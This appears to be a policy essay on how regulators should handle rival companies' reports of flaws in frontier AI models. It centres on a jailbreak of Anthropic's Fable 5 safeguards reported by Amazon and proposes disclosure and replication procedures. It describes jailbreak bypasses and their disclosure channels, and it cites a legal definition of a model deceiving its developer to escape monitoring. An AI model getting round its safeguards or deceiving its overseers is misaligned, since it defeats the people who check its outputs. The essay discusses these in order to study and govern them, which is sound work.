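The European Union's AI Act has two formal channels for complaints about general-purpose models, a category that includes frontier models. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, handles both. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on these models began on 2 August 2026, so neither channel has much of a record yet.

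Article 89 of the EU AI Act gives "downstream providers", companies that build AI systems on a model, the right to complain that the model's developer has broken the Act. A complaint must identify a contact at the developer, describe the facts, name the provisions at issue and explain why the company thinks the developer broke them. The company does not have to disclose its commercial interests. The definition of a downstream provider also includes a company that builds on its own model, so, read literally, it could let a rival complain about a developer whose model it has never used in a product.

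Article 90 of the EU AI Act lets a scientific panel of independent experts send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the Act's category of models with systemic risk. Companies have no right to request an alert. The panel's members must declare their own interests, but an alert need not disclose the interests of anyone who supplied the information.

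The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to let developers and any member of the public report a "critical safety incident". Reports must include the date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. Cal OES's page on the law, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, links to a portal that accepts these reports confidentially.

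The law would not have covered Amazon's finding. Amazon's researchers had found a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards, and nobody had reported any injury from it. Most of the law's definitions of an incident require actual harm, such as an injury after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

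The office must review reports from developers but may ignore those from the public. It can pass reports to the federal government, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. A rival's complaint could therefore reach the federal government without the developer knowing about it or officials knowing that a rival sent it. The law fines large developers for misleading statements about the catastrophic risks of their own models, but has no similar penalty for misleading the state about another company's models.

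The federal clearinghouse has a different purpose, which is to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm them and help distribute repairs. The executive order of 2 June, as reproduced in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), directed the Treasury to form the clearinghouse with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure. The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing.

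The government launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, and the White House (2026) said it had already begun to take in vulnerabilities. Anyone can report one through VINCE, an online system the government runs with Carnegie Mellon University, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Anthropic has said it would join. Officials would not name the companies taking part, according to Egypt Independent's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026), a republished CNN story. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which of Anthropic's competitors, if any, help decide which flaws deserve attention first.

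K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) reported that two weeks after the launch, the government had still not explained how companies could take part, what would stay confidential or how officials would set priorities. By September, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, could describe the system in more detail, but companies still had reason to worry about liability because the law that protects them when they share such information was due to expire at the end of that month.

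The CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, part of the older version of VINCE, asks for technical details and an explanation of how an attacker would use the flaw. It does not ask about commercial interests. Reporters may use a pseudonym and give an organisation's name only "if applicable". Since 17 November 2026, reports meant for the federal cybersecurity agency CISA have had to go through a successor, VINCE-NT.

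| Channel | Who may use it | What it covers | Must the reporter declare a commercial interest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 89 | Companies that build AI systems on a model | Breaches of the Act | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 90 | The scientific panel | Risks at EU level and models with systemic risk | No, though panel members declare their own |
| California's SB 53 | Developers and the public | Critical safety incidents | No |
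| Gold Eagle, through VINCE | Anyone | Software vulnerabilities | No, on the older form |

These omissions matter little for Gold Eagle, which exists to get flaws repaired, but they matter more for the EU because the Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal. The Commission could ask complainants about their interests without a change in the law, since Article 89 sets only the minimum contents of a complaint.

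A company can also report a jailbreak to the developer, but many developers make this difficult. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, found that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI business exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent the company then called xAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced very dangerous answers, and got only an automatic reply. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but participants must sign confidentiality agreements that stop them from telling governments or other developers about the jailbreaks without permission.

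After the Fable 5 affair, Anthropic opened a less restrictive channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish it once Anthropic has agreed on the timing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to handle such reports for the whole industry. It would verify submitters' identities, grade their findings by a common standard, and notify the affected developers and governments at the same time. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, so he knows these channels well but also has a professional interest in how they develop.

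If a developer ignores reports or demands silence, even a rival can reasonably go to a regulator. Amazon had no such excuse, because it had told Anthropic promptly and Anthropic was willing to discuss the finding.

### Two systems that rely on rivals

American customs law invites companies to report their competitors. When the United States puts extra duties on goods that foreign companies sell unfairly cheaply or with subsidies, some importers avoid them by misstating what the goods are or where they came from. An American manufacturer that loses sales to these imports is often the first to notice. Under the Enforce and Protect Act, which took effect in 2016, it can file an allegation with US Customs and Border Protection and set off a timetable:

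| Step | Deadline | What customs needs |
|---|---|---|
| Open an investigation | 15 business days after receiving the allegation | Information that reasonably suggests evasion |
| Impose interim measures | 90 calendar days after opening | Reasonable suspicion |
| Decide the case | 300 calendar days after opening, or 360 if it is complicated | Substantial evidence |
| Review the decision, if a party asks within 30 business days | 60 business days after the request | A fresh look at the record |

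The rival's allegation can open the case, but customs then gathers its own evidence. It can send questionnaires to the importer and the foreign manufacturer, check shipping records and visit factories. The rival remains a party and may submit further facts and arguments. Interim measures usually require the importer to deposit the extra duties in cash, and customs delays calculating the final amount owed.

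Only an "interested party" may file an allegation with Customs. The category covers domestic producers, unions and trade associations, as well as importers and foreign exporters of the goods. The allegation must explain how the filer qualifies, so Customs knows from the start what kind of stake the filer has. Customs also requires those who submit information to certify that it is accurate.

The accused importer is in a weaker position. Customs has 95 days after opening a case to notify the importer, who may learn of the investigation only when the interim measures begin. Importers also struggled to see the evidence against them until an appeals court intervened in *Royal Brush*. Anthropic likewise faced a restriction before it had seen the evidence, although the government took about a day rather than three months.

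Customs found evasion in most of the decisions it has published. That is encouraging for a system that relies on competitors' allegations, but the published decisions overstate how reliable those allegations are, because customs does not publish the ones it declines to investigate. Customs cases are also easier to resolve than disputes over jailbreaks, because whether a shipment came from China or Malaysia is a question of fact and customs already holds many of the records. If the importer wins, customs can refund its deposit with interest, but there is no similar way to compensate a developer for weeks of lost customers.

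European competition law has a similar entry requirement but a much slower procedure. Anyone may send the Commission information about a suspected cartel or abuse of market power, but to make a formal complaint, a company has to show a "legitimate interest", usually by explaining how the conduct harms it. Complainants must also state their relationship to the accused company, such as customer or competitor, on the official form.

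The Commission first examines the complaint and may discuss it informally with the complainant. It aims to say within four months whether it intends to investigate further. If it plans to reject the complaint, it must give its reasons and let the complainant respond. A complainant that persists is entitled to a formal decision, which it can challenge in court. The Commission may set priorities and reject a complaint that doesn't matter enough to the EU as a whole, even if it could be correct.

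Most formal complaints end without a finding against the accused company. Successful ones can take many years, and courts may still overturn the resulting decisions. Foundem, a British price-comparison site, complained about Google's search results in 2009. The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. The chipmaker AMD complained about its rival Intel in 2000, and the Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, but the EU courts later annulled that fine.

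Complainants may also withdraw for commercial reasons. Microsoft complained to the Commission about Google in 2011, and in 2016 the two companies agreed to withdraw their regulatory complaints against each other, but the Commission's investigations of Google continued. An AI regulator should likewise take responsibility for any case it opens, because the reporter may settle with the developer while the flaw remains.

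These systems require complainants to have an interest in the dispute, whereas an AI regulator might be tempted to refuse findings from anyone who has one. The requirement keeps out people with no connection to the dispute and identifies those who deserve a right to be heard, but it does little to show who is telling the truth. Copying it exactly would be a mistake, because it would turn away a university researcher who found a dangerous jailbreak and had nothing to gain. The useful part is the declaration of interest, which everyone could make, including people who declare that they have none.

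### Reports that Chinese companies copied American models

American developers have made accusations of their own. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled its models, and repeated the charge to a congressional committee in February 2026. Later that month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

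Both companies had a commercial interest, since the Chinese developers sell competing models at lower prices. Anthropic also argued that its findings strengthened the case for export controls on advanced chips, which it already supported and which would hold back the same competitors. But only Anthropic had the records of what those accounts had asked Claude, so a government that refused evidence from interested parties would have had to do without those records.

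If security agencies later make the same accusation, they could be relying on the developers' records, their own intelligence or both, so their agreement does not necessarily confirm what the developers reported. The records can show that thousands of accounts behaved alike, but linking those accounts to a particular company requires further evidence, such as payment details or internet addresses. Intelligence agencies may be able to confirm that link in ways a developer cannot. But if they mainly reviewed what the developers sent them, their accusation would be an official endorsement of the same evidence rather than a second source. Without revealing any secrets, agencies can state which of their conclusions depend on information from the developers.

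American developers have a reason to exaggerate how much the copying mattered, because copying makes their competitors' progress look like theft. Their records are good evidence of how many exchanges took place, but they cannot show how much a competitor's model improved as a result. Measuring that would require examining how the Chinese companies trained their models, or training similar models with and without the copied answers.

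## What a submission must disclose

A regulator that accepts test results from interested parties as evidence has to make them disclose information they would rather omit. The main precedent is in American drug law. Since 2007, a company that asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act against a competitor's pending drug has had to include evidence against its own case, state when it learned the facts and name anyone who is paying it.

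### The certification in drug law

The FDA created citizen petitions in the 1970s so that ordinary people could ask it to act on a danger or change a rule. Drug companies also used them against cheaper generics, because the FDA had to answer every petition on its merits, which could delay a generic's approval. The companies had a reason to want that delay, since a brand-name drug loses 45% to 90% of its market share within a year of a generic's arrival, according to figures cited in *Citizen Petitions* (Carrier and Minniti, 2016).

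A company could profit from a petition that the FDA was certain to reject, because the delay could be worth far more than the cost of the petition. *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games* (Feldman, Frondorf and colleagues, 2017) notes that the hepatitis C drug Sovaldi sold at a rate of almost $2 billion every three months in 2014, so delaying even a 10% price cut by three months would have been worth about $198 million. It also cites a petition that delayed a generic version of the antidepressant Wellbutrin XL by 133 days, which cost consumers $600 million.

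Congress responded in 2007 with section 505(q) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Senator Edward Kennedy said was meant to address "attempts to derail generic drug approvals". The FDA may no longer delay a generic because of a petition unless public health requires it, and it had to answer within 180 days, which Congress later cut to 150. Petitioners must also sign a certification, which FDA's *Citizen Petitions and Petitions for Stay of Action Subject to Section 505(q)* (2019) sets out in full. Under penalty of perjury, the signer declares that:

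- the petition includes all the information and views it relies on;
- it includes representative unfavourable information that the petitioner knows about;
- the signer took reasonable steps to make sure that others disclosed such information to them;
- the party behind the petition first learned the facts on or about a stated date;
- any payment for filing the petition came, or will come, from the people or organisations named.

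The duty to take reasonable steps stops a company from choosing a signer who knows nothing. For example, if a host's testers work behind an information barrier, the signer would have to ask them about their failed tests.

The FDA will not review a petition if the certification differs from the required wording by even one word, or if its date lacks a day ("May 2010" is not enough). A petitioner who leaves out the certification cannot add it later and must withdraw the petition and start again. The FDA estimates that preparing the certification takes 30 minutes, so the burden on an honest company is small. An AI regulator could also require fixed wording, but it should treat a submission with a missing date as a tip instead of ignoring it.

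A petition to the FDA shows why a submission should disclose when the submitter learned of its evidence. Mutual Pharmaceuticals, which already sold a generic version of the blood pressure drug felodipine, asked the FDA in November 2007 to approve no more generic versions until it had decided whether Seville orange juice affected the drug. Mutual certified that it had learned of the relevant study on 5 November 2007. In a footnote to its reply, the FDA pointed out that the study had come out in 2001, before Mutual's product was approved. It rejected the main request in April 2008 and approved a competitor's generic the same day. Mutual may have overlooked the study for six years, but without the certified date the FDA would have had no claim about timing to question.

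### What happened after 2007

The certification did not stop the petitions. Carrier and Minniti examined all 124 petitions filed under section 505(q) between 2011 and 2015. Brand-name companies filed 92% of them, and the FDA denied 92% of those on which it made a substantive decision (100 of 109). The denial rate was 98% for petitions filed within six months of the expiry of a patent or other legal protection. The average length of petitions more than doubled over the five years, and the FDA granted only 3% of those longer than average.

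The 92% denial rate depends partly on how the researchers classified mixed decisions. The FDA granted 23 petitions in part, and Carrier and Minniti counted 17 of these as denials because the company won only something minor, such as a promise of information. Counting only outright denials would give a rate of about three-quarters. A denial also doesn't prove that a petition was baseless, because the FDA sometimes denies petitions without comment to avoid ruling on part of a generic drug application before deciding on the whole.

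Feldman and colleagues identified 249 petitions from 2000 to 2012 that could have delayed a generic drug, and could compare the timing of 158 of them with the date the FDA approved the generic. The largest group, 21%, arrived in the last six months before approval, although the average application took about four years. The share that arrived in the last 18 months rose from 41% before the 2007 law to 56% after it.

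The law itself may have caused part of that rise. Once the FDA had to answer petitions faster, it could approve generics sooner, so a petition would look later than it would have before. Feldman and colleagues also had to work out for themselves which generic most petitions concerned. Still, many petitions complained of defects in the generic's application, and a company that reported such defects promptly would tend to do so early.

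The law also let the FDA reject a petition quickly if its main purpose was delay and it raised no valid issue on its face. The agency found this test "extremely difficult to meet" and, as of 2014, had never used the power. In 2019 it issued guidance that listed signs of a delaying motive and said it would refer petitions with that motive to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The signs include waiting unreasonably long after learning the facts, raising issues one petition at a time, supplying little data, and demanding stricter standards for a competitor's product than for one's own.

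Petitions have since become rare. The FDA received four in fiscal year 2023, none of which delayed an approval, according to its *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications*. The agency thinks its guidance may have contributed. But the same guidance also narrowed the definition of a 505(q) petition to those where a decision on the generic is due within 150 days, which probably explains some of the decline. The certification had been in force for more than a decade by then, which suggests it gave officials useful information but was a weak deterrent by itself.

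### Testers, payers and stakes

An AI submission should name the people who chose the tests, ran them, edited the report and decided to send it, and each person's employer. The staff who run a test can have different incentives from the company as a whole, as in the earlier example of a host with $40 billion invested in a developer. The submitter should also name anyone who paid for the work or asked for it. The same questions apply to experts the developer recruits, as Anthropic did when it sent Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris.

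The drug certification asks who paid for the petition but not what the petitioner owns or sells. That works tolerably well for drugs, because officials already know that the maker of a brand-name drug wants to keep generics away. For AI companies the submitter should list:

- shares in the developer and its competitors, including loans that can turn into shares and any planned purchases;
- contracts with the developer, such as hosting fees and commitments to buy computing capacity;
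- products that compete with the model;
- the estimated gain or loss on each if the regulator withdrew the model, with the assumptions behind the estimate.

The submitter should also disclose any agreement that limits what it can tell the regulator, such as the confidentiality terms that OpenAI and Anthropic attach to some rewards for jailbreaks. Otherwise officials may assume that evidence the submitter cannot share does not exist.

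### Every test, including those that found nothing

The FDA requires petitioners to include "representative" unfavourable information, not all of it, which leaves them some room to choose. An AI tester should have to list every test it ran, because the number of tests changes what a positive result means.

Suppose a tester compares two equally capable models on 20 tasks. On each task there is a 5% chance that luck alone will make the first model look clearly more dangerous. The chance of no false alarm on any task is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36%. The tester therefore has about a 64% chance of finding at least one task on which the first model looks clearly more dangerous.

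| Independent tests | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

If the tester reports only the alarming task, officials will think the result had a 5% chance of being a fluke. If they know about all 20 tasks, they will expect about one false alarm. Four or more alarms would be much stronger evidence, since luck would produce that many less than 2% of the time.

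These figures assume that the tests are independent. Twenty rewordings of one prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so the chance of a false alarm would be closer to 5% than to 64%. The submitter should therefore say which tests were variations on others. The calculation matters for claims that a model is more dangerous than others or has weaker safeguards, rather than for claims that a jailbreak worked at all.

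A submitter could still understate how many tests it ran by calling the failed ones "preliminary". The regulator should define a test as starting with the first prompt, and require the submitter to list abandoned tests and earlier versions, with the number of attempts at each. If the submitter used the developer's own service, the developer can check the list against its usage records. A cloud host that tested the model on its own servers may hold the only records, so an outsider needs to be able to inspect them.

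The submitter should run the same tests on other models, with the same tools and number of attempts, and report the results for every model it tried. A company that has its own model should have to include it. The FDA treats a demand for stricter standards on a competitor as a sign of bad faith, and a company's results for its own model would show whether it is applying a similar double standard.

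### Dates, contacts and trading

The date a company first learned of a problem helps officials see whether it held the finding back until the most damaging time, such as the week of a competitor's launch. A test can run for weeks, so the submitter should give separate dates for the first suspicious result and its confirmation. In Amazon's case, these dates would have shown whether its researchers found the problem after Fable 5's release or earlier, while preparing to offer the model to customers.

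The submitter should also say when it told the developer, what it sent and what reply it received. A submitter that went straight to the regulator should explain why. A submitter that did contact the developer may have no proof that its message was received. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the feedback button in Google's own products, they got no acknowledgement and had no way to track the report. A copy of the message and the time it was sent should therefore be enough.

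An AI submission should list calls and meetings about the finding with any part of government, including those that officials requested. The people who decide may not be the people who first heard the complaint, as happened with Fable 5. A Federal Communications Commission rule would suit such cases. In many of its proceedings, companies may argue their case to officials in private, but they must then file a memo, generally within two business days, that names those present and summarises what they said.

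Disclosing trades matters more now that Anthropic's shares are public, because someone who knows that a regulator may soon withdraw a model can sell the developer's shares or buy a competitor's. The submitter should list trades by the company, its testers and any executive who knew of the finding, from the start of testing until the regulator decides. Officials should know about any bet against the developer before they act, and securities regulators may want to know too. Such a bet doesn't make the finding false, and the record of short sellers suggests that some people bet heavily because they have good evidence.

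### Why disclosing an interest is not enough

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked students to estimate the value of coins in a jar. The students saw the jar briefly from a distance and received advice from others who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high.

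| Adviser's position | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for accuracy | About $16 | About $14 |
| Paid for high estimates, not disclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| Paid for high estimates, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

Students who knew about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the advisers' extra exaggeration. The researchers suggested that advisers exaggerated more because they expected students to discount the advice and felt freer to mislead people who had been warned.

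Later experiments found conditions in which disclosure works better. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009) let recipients pay to punish advisers, and disclosure combined with this threat reduced bias in the advice. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found that advisers were more likely to refuse a conflict of interest if they would have to disclose it. An AI company can't easily give up a stake worth billions before it reports a flaw, but it can assign the testing to staff whose pay doesn't depend on that stake.

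Disclosure can also put pressure on the recipient. In experiments by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), people trusted advice less after the adviser admitted a conflict but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased if they learned of the conflict from someone else or could decide in private. An official on the phone with a chief executive is in a similar position, which is another reason to get the disclosure in writing.

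These experiments were mostly small games with little money at stake. The students guessing at the jar could not check the advice they were given, but a regulator with a full list of tests can check an evaluator's report. Officials can use the declaration of interests to decide where to look for omissions, but the test records will usually be more useful for correcting a biased report.

### One deadline for rivals and for Google

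Google's Project Zero limits its own discretion by publishing its rules in advance. Under the policy it adopted in 2021, if a company fixes a flaw within the usual 90 days, Project Zero normally waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, to give users time to install the fix. If the company misses the deadline, Project Zero publishes at once, or up to 14 days later if a fix is about to arrive. For flaws attackers are already using, the deadline is seven days. In July 2025, the team began a trial in which, within about a week of reporting a flaw, it announces that it has done so, naming the company and product but giving no technical details.

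The same deadlines apply to Google. By Google's own figures, Project Zero reported 84 flaws to Apple, 80 to Microsoft and 56 to Google from 2019 to 2021. Google took an average of 44 days to fix them, compared with 69 for Apple and 83 for Microsoft. In 2022, the team publicly criticised phone makers for failing to pass on fixes for a graphics chip, and named Google's Pixel among the affected phones.

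Microsoft objected in January 2015 when Google's Project Zero, following its fixed disclosure deadline, published a Windows flaw two days before the scheduled repair, despite Microsoft's request to wait. Google added a 14-day extension to the deadline the following month. A fixed deadline prevents a company from timing its reports to hurt a competitor, but Project Zero chooses which products to examine. An AI company that reports a competitor's model to a regulator should therefore state what rule it followed, whether it tests its own models in the same way, and whether it reports its own failures to the same regulator.

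### A completed form

The invented host from the earlier example, here called Corvane, owns $40 billion of a listed developer called Talmere. It sells access to Talmere 3 and also sells a model of its own, Corvane One. Its completed form might look like this:

| Item | Corvane's answer |
|---|---|
| Finding | With its safeguards on, Talmere 3 gave answers that it should have refused on two of 20 security tests |
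| Testers | Six security staff who report to the head of risk; their pay does not depend on sales or findings |
| Who paid or asked | Corvane paid; nobody outside the company asked for the tests |
| Interests if the regulator withdraws the model | Stake: −$2.0 billion, assuming a 5% fall. Hosting fees: −$0.3 billion. Sales of Corvane One: +$0.5 billion. Net: −$1.8 billion |
| Other holdings and limits on disclosure | None |
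| First knowledge | 22 February 2027; confirmed 23 February 2027 |
| Tests run | 20 tests with 100 attempts each. Test A succeeded 14 times and test B three times; 18 tests found nothing. Corvane abandoned one further test after a software fault |
| Comparison models, same tests and attempts | Corvane One: 12 successes on test A and two on test B. An older public model: none on either |
| Unfavourable evidence | Corvane One has nearly the same weakness; every software flaw used in test A was already public |
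| Developer told | 23 February 2027, with full records; Talmere replied the next day that it was working on a fix |
| Contacts with officials | One call on 2 March 2027 from the head of risk to the regulator's reporting desk; memo attached |
| Trading | None by the company. One tester sold 100 Talmere shares on 25 February 2027 |
| Rule followed | Corvane gives every developer the same deadline, and reported Corvane One's results to the regulator on the same day |
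| Signatures | Head of testing for the test records; head of risk for everything else, 3 March 2027 |

The comparison models are the most important disclosure here. If Corvane had listed only the older comparison model, Talmere 3 would have looked uniquely dangerous. The results for Corvane One suggest that newer models share the weakness, and that restricting Talmere 3 alone might send customers to a product with the same problem. The tester's share sale needs an explanation because it came three days after the first suspicious result, but such a small sale is unlikely to account for the finding.

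### Penalties for false statements

In the United States, perjury carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the signer knew the statement was false, which protects people who make honest mistakes. Exact questions make a lie easier to prove. A company can dispute whether a missing result was "representative", but it would find it much harder to explain why it declared 20 tests when it had logged 200.

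A fixed fine may not deter a company that stands to gain hundreds of millions of dollars. A bill in the U.S. Congress (2025) would let the FTC act against sham petitions about generic drugs. According to *Stop STALLING Act*, a page on the bill tracker PolicySoup, the civil penalties would depend on the company's revenue or the number of days involved, and the FTC could presume that a petition was part of a sham if health officials had referred it as an attempt at delay. The bill was still on the Senate's calendar in mid-2026.

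Penalties also have to be timely. In 2017 the FTC sued Shire ViroPharma, alleging that the company's 43 submissions to the FDA had delayed generic versions of the drug Vancocin. The courts dismissed the case because the submissions had ended years earlier and the law the FTC relied on covered only current or imminent violations.

An AI regulator can impose some consequences faster than a court. It should let submitters correct honest mistakes without penalty if they do so promptly and before anyone challenges them. If a company knowingly leaves out tests or hides an interest, the regulator should stop relying on its submission, publish the reason and refer the matter to prosecutors and the competition authorities. For, say, two years, it could also refuse to use that company's tests as evidence. It should still accept the company's tips, because a company that lied about its shares may have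 found a real flaw.

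## Checking the evidence and hearing the developer

Even a signed submission gives only one side's account, so before a regulator treats it as fact, testers with no stake in the outcome have to repeat the work, and the developer has to see the evidence and respond to it. Officials restricted Fable 5 about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent, and most of the publicly known checks came after the restriction.

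### One office and one file

Amazon's finding reached the government through several officials. Jassy raised it with the White House and then with Bessent, other companies called other officials, and Lutnick signed the letter. A single intake office could have asked each caller whether it had run its own test or had only heard about Amazon's. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA handle jailbreak reports together, but one of them should hold the complete file. CAISI is the better choice because it already works with developers and cannot restrict a model itself.

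Executives will keep calling cabinet secretaries. An official who takes such a call should refer the caller to the intake office and send that office a note the same day. The note should record the time, who was on the call, what the caller claimed, any documents the caller promised and whether the official had asked for the call. The caller should get a copy and a day to correct it. A note like this would have settled whether officials asked Amazon for its opinion or Amazon volunteered it.

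In formal hearings at American agencies, officials who receive a private message about a case must put it on the public record, with a memo describing anything said aloud. Congress exempted export controls from the law that requires this, so the Commerce Department would have to adopt such a rule voluntarily unless Congress imposed one.

The office should next preserve the evidence, because a developer that hears about a flaw will start to fix it, and testers can't observe the flaw after it is fixed. The record should contain every prompt and answer, including failed attempts, along with the model's date and version, its settings, the tools it could use and which safeguards were on. It should also state whether the tester reached the model through the developer or a host, since the two may run different versions. The office can compute a digital fingerprint of each file in the record, a short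 code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file.

The developer should keep a working copy of the model and its safeguards as they were on the day of the report. Anthropic evidently did something similar, because it says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards.

### Repeating the test

The people who repeat the test should have no stake in the result, financial or otherwise. The NSA had reportedly wanted export controls before Fable 5 came out, so it was a poor choice to do this work alone. US and British government testers had examined the model before its release, so confirming Amazon's finding would have meant admitting that they had missed something. A government institute can reduce that problem by assigning staff who did not work on the earlier tests.

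The testers should start from the written record alone. If the technique doesn't work for them, they can send the submitter written questions, copying the developer, and note what help they needed. A technique that works only with coaching from its inventors is less useful to an attacker. The submitter should not grade the model's answers or choose which attempts count.

The number of attempts a neutral tester needs depends on the success rate the submitter reports. In the invented case of Corvane and Talmere 3, test A succeeded in 14 of 100 attempts and test B in three. If those rates are right, a tester who tries test A 20 times has only a 5% chance of seeing no successes. With test B, all 20 attempts would fail more than half the time, and the tester would need about 100 attempts to reduce that chance to 5%. Dividing three by the reported success rate gives the number of attempts needed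 to reach 5%, which is about 21 for test A and 100 for test B.

A day is usually enough for this step if the records are complete. The UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 from scratch, and repeating somebody else's work should be easier. If the records are incomplete, the day should start when the submitter completes them. Otherwise a rival could use up the day and then complain that the regulator had done nothing.

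### Other models and harder tasks

Reproducing a jailbreak shows that it works. To find out whether it gives an attacker anything new, the testers have to give the same tasks to other models, using the easiest method that works on each. If an older model does the same work when simply asked, the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new, even if it fails on the older model. The testers should also try the jailbreak on competing models, in case they share the weakness.

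The comparison should include an older model from the same developer, the leading models from the developer's main competitors and the submitter's own model, if it has one. It should also include the best model whose weights anyone can download, because no regulator can withdraw it. Every model should get a fair number of attempts, because a weaker model that fails ten times out of ten could still have a true success rate as high as 26%, while 100 failures out of 100 would lower that limit to about 3%.

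It is harder to establish how far someone could take the technique. This was the administration's main worry about Fable 5, and an argument over the phone couldn't resolve it. Anthropic later said that Fable 5's safeguards were meant to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find. Neutral testers could check that directly by choosing tasks that Mythos can do without its safeguards and weaker models cannot, then spending a fixed time trying to get Fable 5 to do them with the reported technique. One clear success would support the government's case. Repeated failure would support Anthropic's only if the testers were skilled and tried hard, so they should record their hours and methods.

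### The developer's reply and the written result

The developer should receive the evidence when the neutral testers start work, so that it can begin a fix and point out errors early. The preserved copy prevents it from quietly repairing the flaw and then denying that it ever existed. The developer can also provide usage records, which nobody else has except perhaps a host, and which may show whether anyone has already used the technique in an attack.

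The developer should reply in writing, to the same standard as the submission, and give the number of attempts and the settings for every test. In June, Anthropic made its case to officials by phone. According to Axios, it argued that the jailbreak was simple, that other models could do the same and that Fable 5's safety systems had not failed. These claims mattered, but neither side could test them during a call.

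To protect dangerous details throughout the process, the full prompts should go only to the neutral testers and a small, named team at the developer, with a log of who opens them. Everyone else can work from a summary that describes what the technique achieved but not how. Restricting access too tightly, however, can hinder repairs. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warned that export controls could stop some of Anthropic's foreign researchers from using the model they were supposed to repair. An order that restricts a model should therefore exempt the people fixing it.

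The intake office should finish with a short written result that lists what the testers confirmed, what they could not confirm and what the parties still dispute, with the developer's reply attached. It can publish a version without the dangerous details once a fix is in place. For a model that runs on the developer's or a host's servers, the whole procedure could fit into a week:

| Time after a complete submission | Step |
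|---|---|
| 1 hour | Log the submission, preserve the files and send the evidence to the developer |
| 24 hours | Repeat the reported test |
| 3 days | Finish the comparison with other models and a first attempt at harder tasks |
| 5 days | Receive the developer's written reply |
| 7 days | Issue the written result |

If Amazon had sent complete records on the evening of 11 June, this timetable would have ended on 18 June, 12 days before the Commerce Department lifted the controls. If attackers are already using a technique, a week is too long to wait, and the regulator may have to act on the 24-hour result alone.

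### What testers checked after the Fable 5 order

At least one check may have come before the order. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that the White House asked the NSA to audit Amazon's findings, and that the agency concluded that the guardrails could be removed. That audit would have confirmed that the bypass worked, but not that it gave attackers anything they couldn't get elsewhere.

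After the order, Anthropic gave other models the tasks from Amazon's report. It names three models that found the same vulnerabilities and eight that produced the same exploit demonstration, but its published account omits how many attempts each model needed. Anthropic also reviewed the report with the government and Amazon, and trained its new classifier. CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after that change, but the public has only Anthropic's description of CAISI's verdict.

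| Check | Could it have come before the order? |
|---|---|
| Repeat Amazon's test on Fable 5 | Yes, within hours, using Amazon's records |
| Give the same tasks to other models | Yes, within about a day, using ordinary accounts |
| Go through the report with Amazon and Anthropic | Yes, since officials were already talking to both |
| See how far an attacker could take the technique | Partly; a first attempt takes a day or two, a confident answer longer |
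| Test the new classifier | No, because Anthropic had not built it yet |

The comparison with other models was the most useful check officials could have made quickly. Anthropic told them on the Friday that publicly available models could do the same things, and a government tester with a GPT-5.5 account could have started checking that claim the same afternoon. The result might not have changed the decision, because officials were worried about what else Mythos could do. But they would have known that their case depended on capabilities nobody had yet reached through the bypass.

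Lutnick ended the controls with another letter. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for its models, and that Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic therefore knew its own position, but other developers need to know which of Amazon's claims the government had confirmed, so that they can judge what kind of finding might get their own models withdrawn.

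### The right to see the evidence

American courts have ruled against the government for withholding evidence in two cases that resemble this one. Ralls, a company with two Chinese owners, bought four American companies in 2012 to build wind farms in Oregon, near a Navy site. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases for security risks, objected, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the companies. Ralls had argued its case to the committee without seeing the evidence against it.

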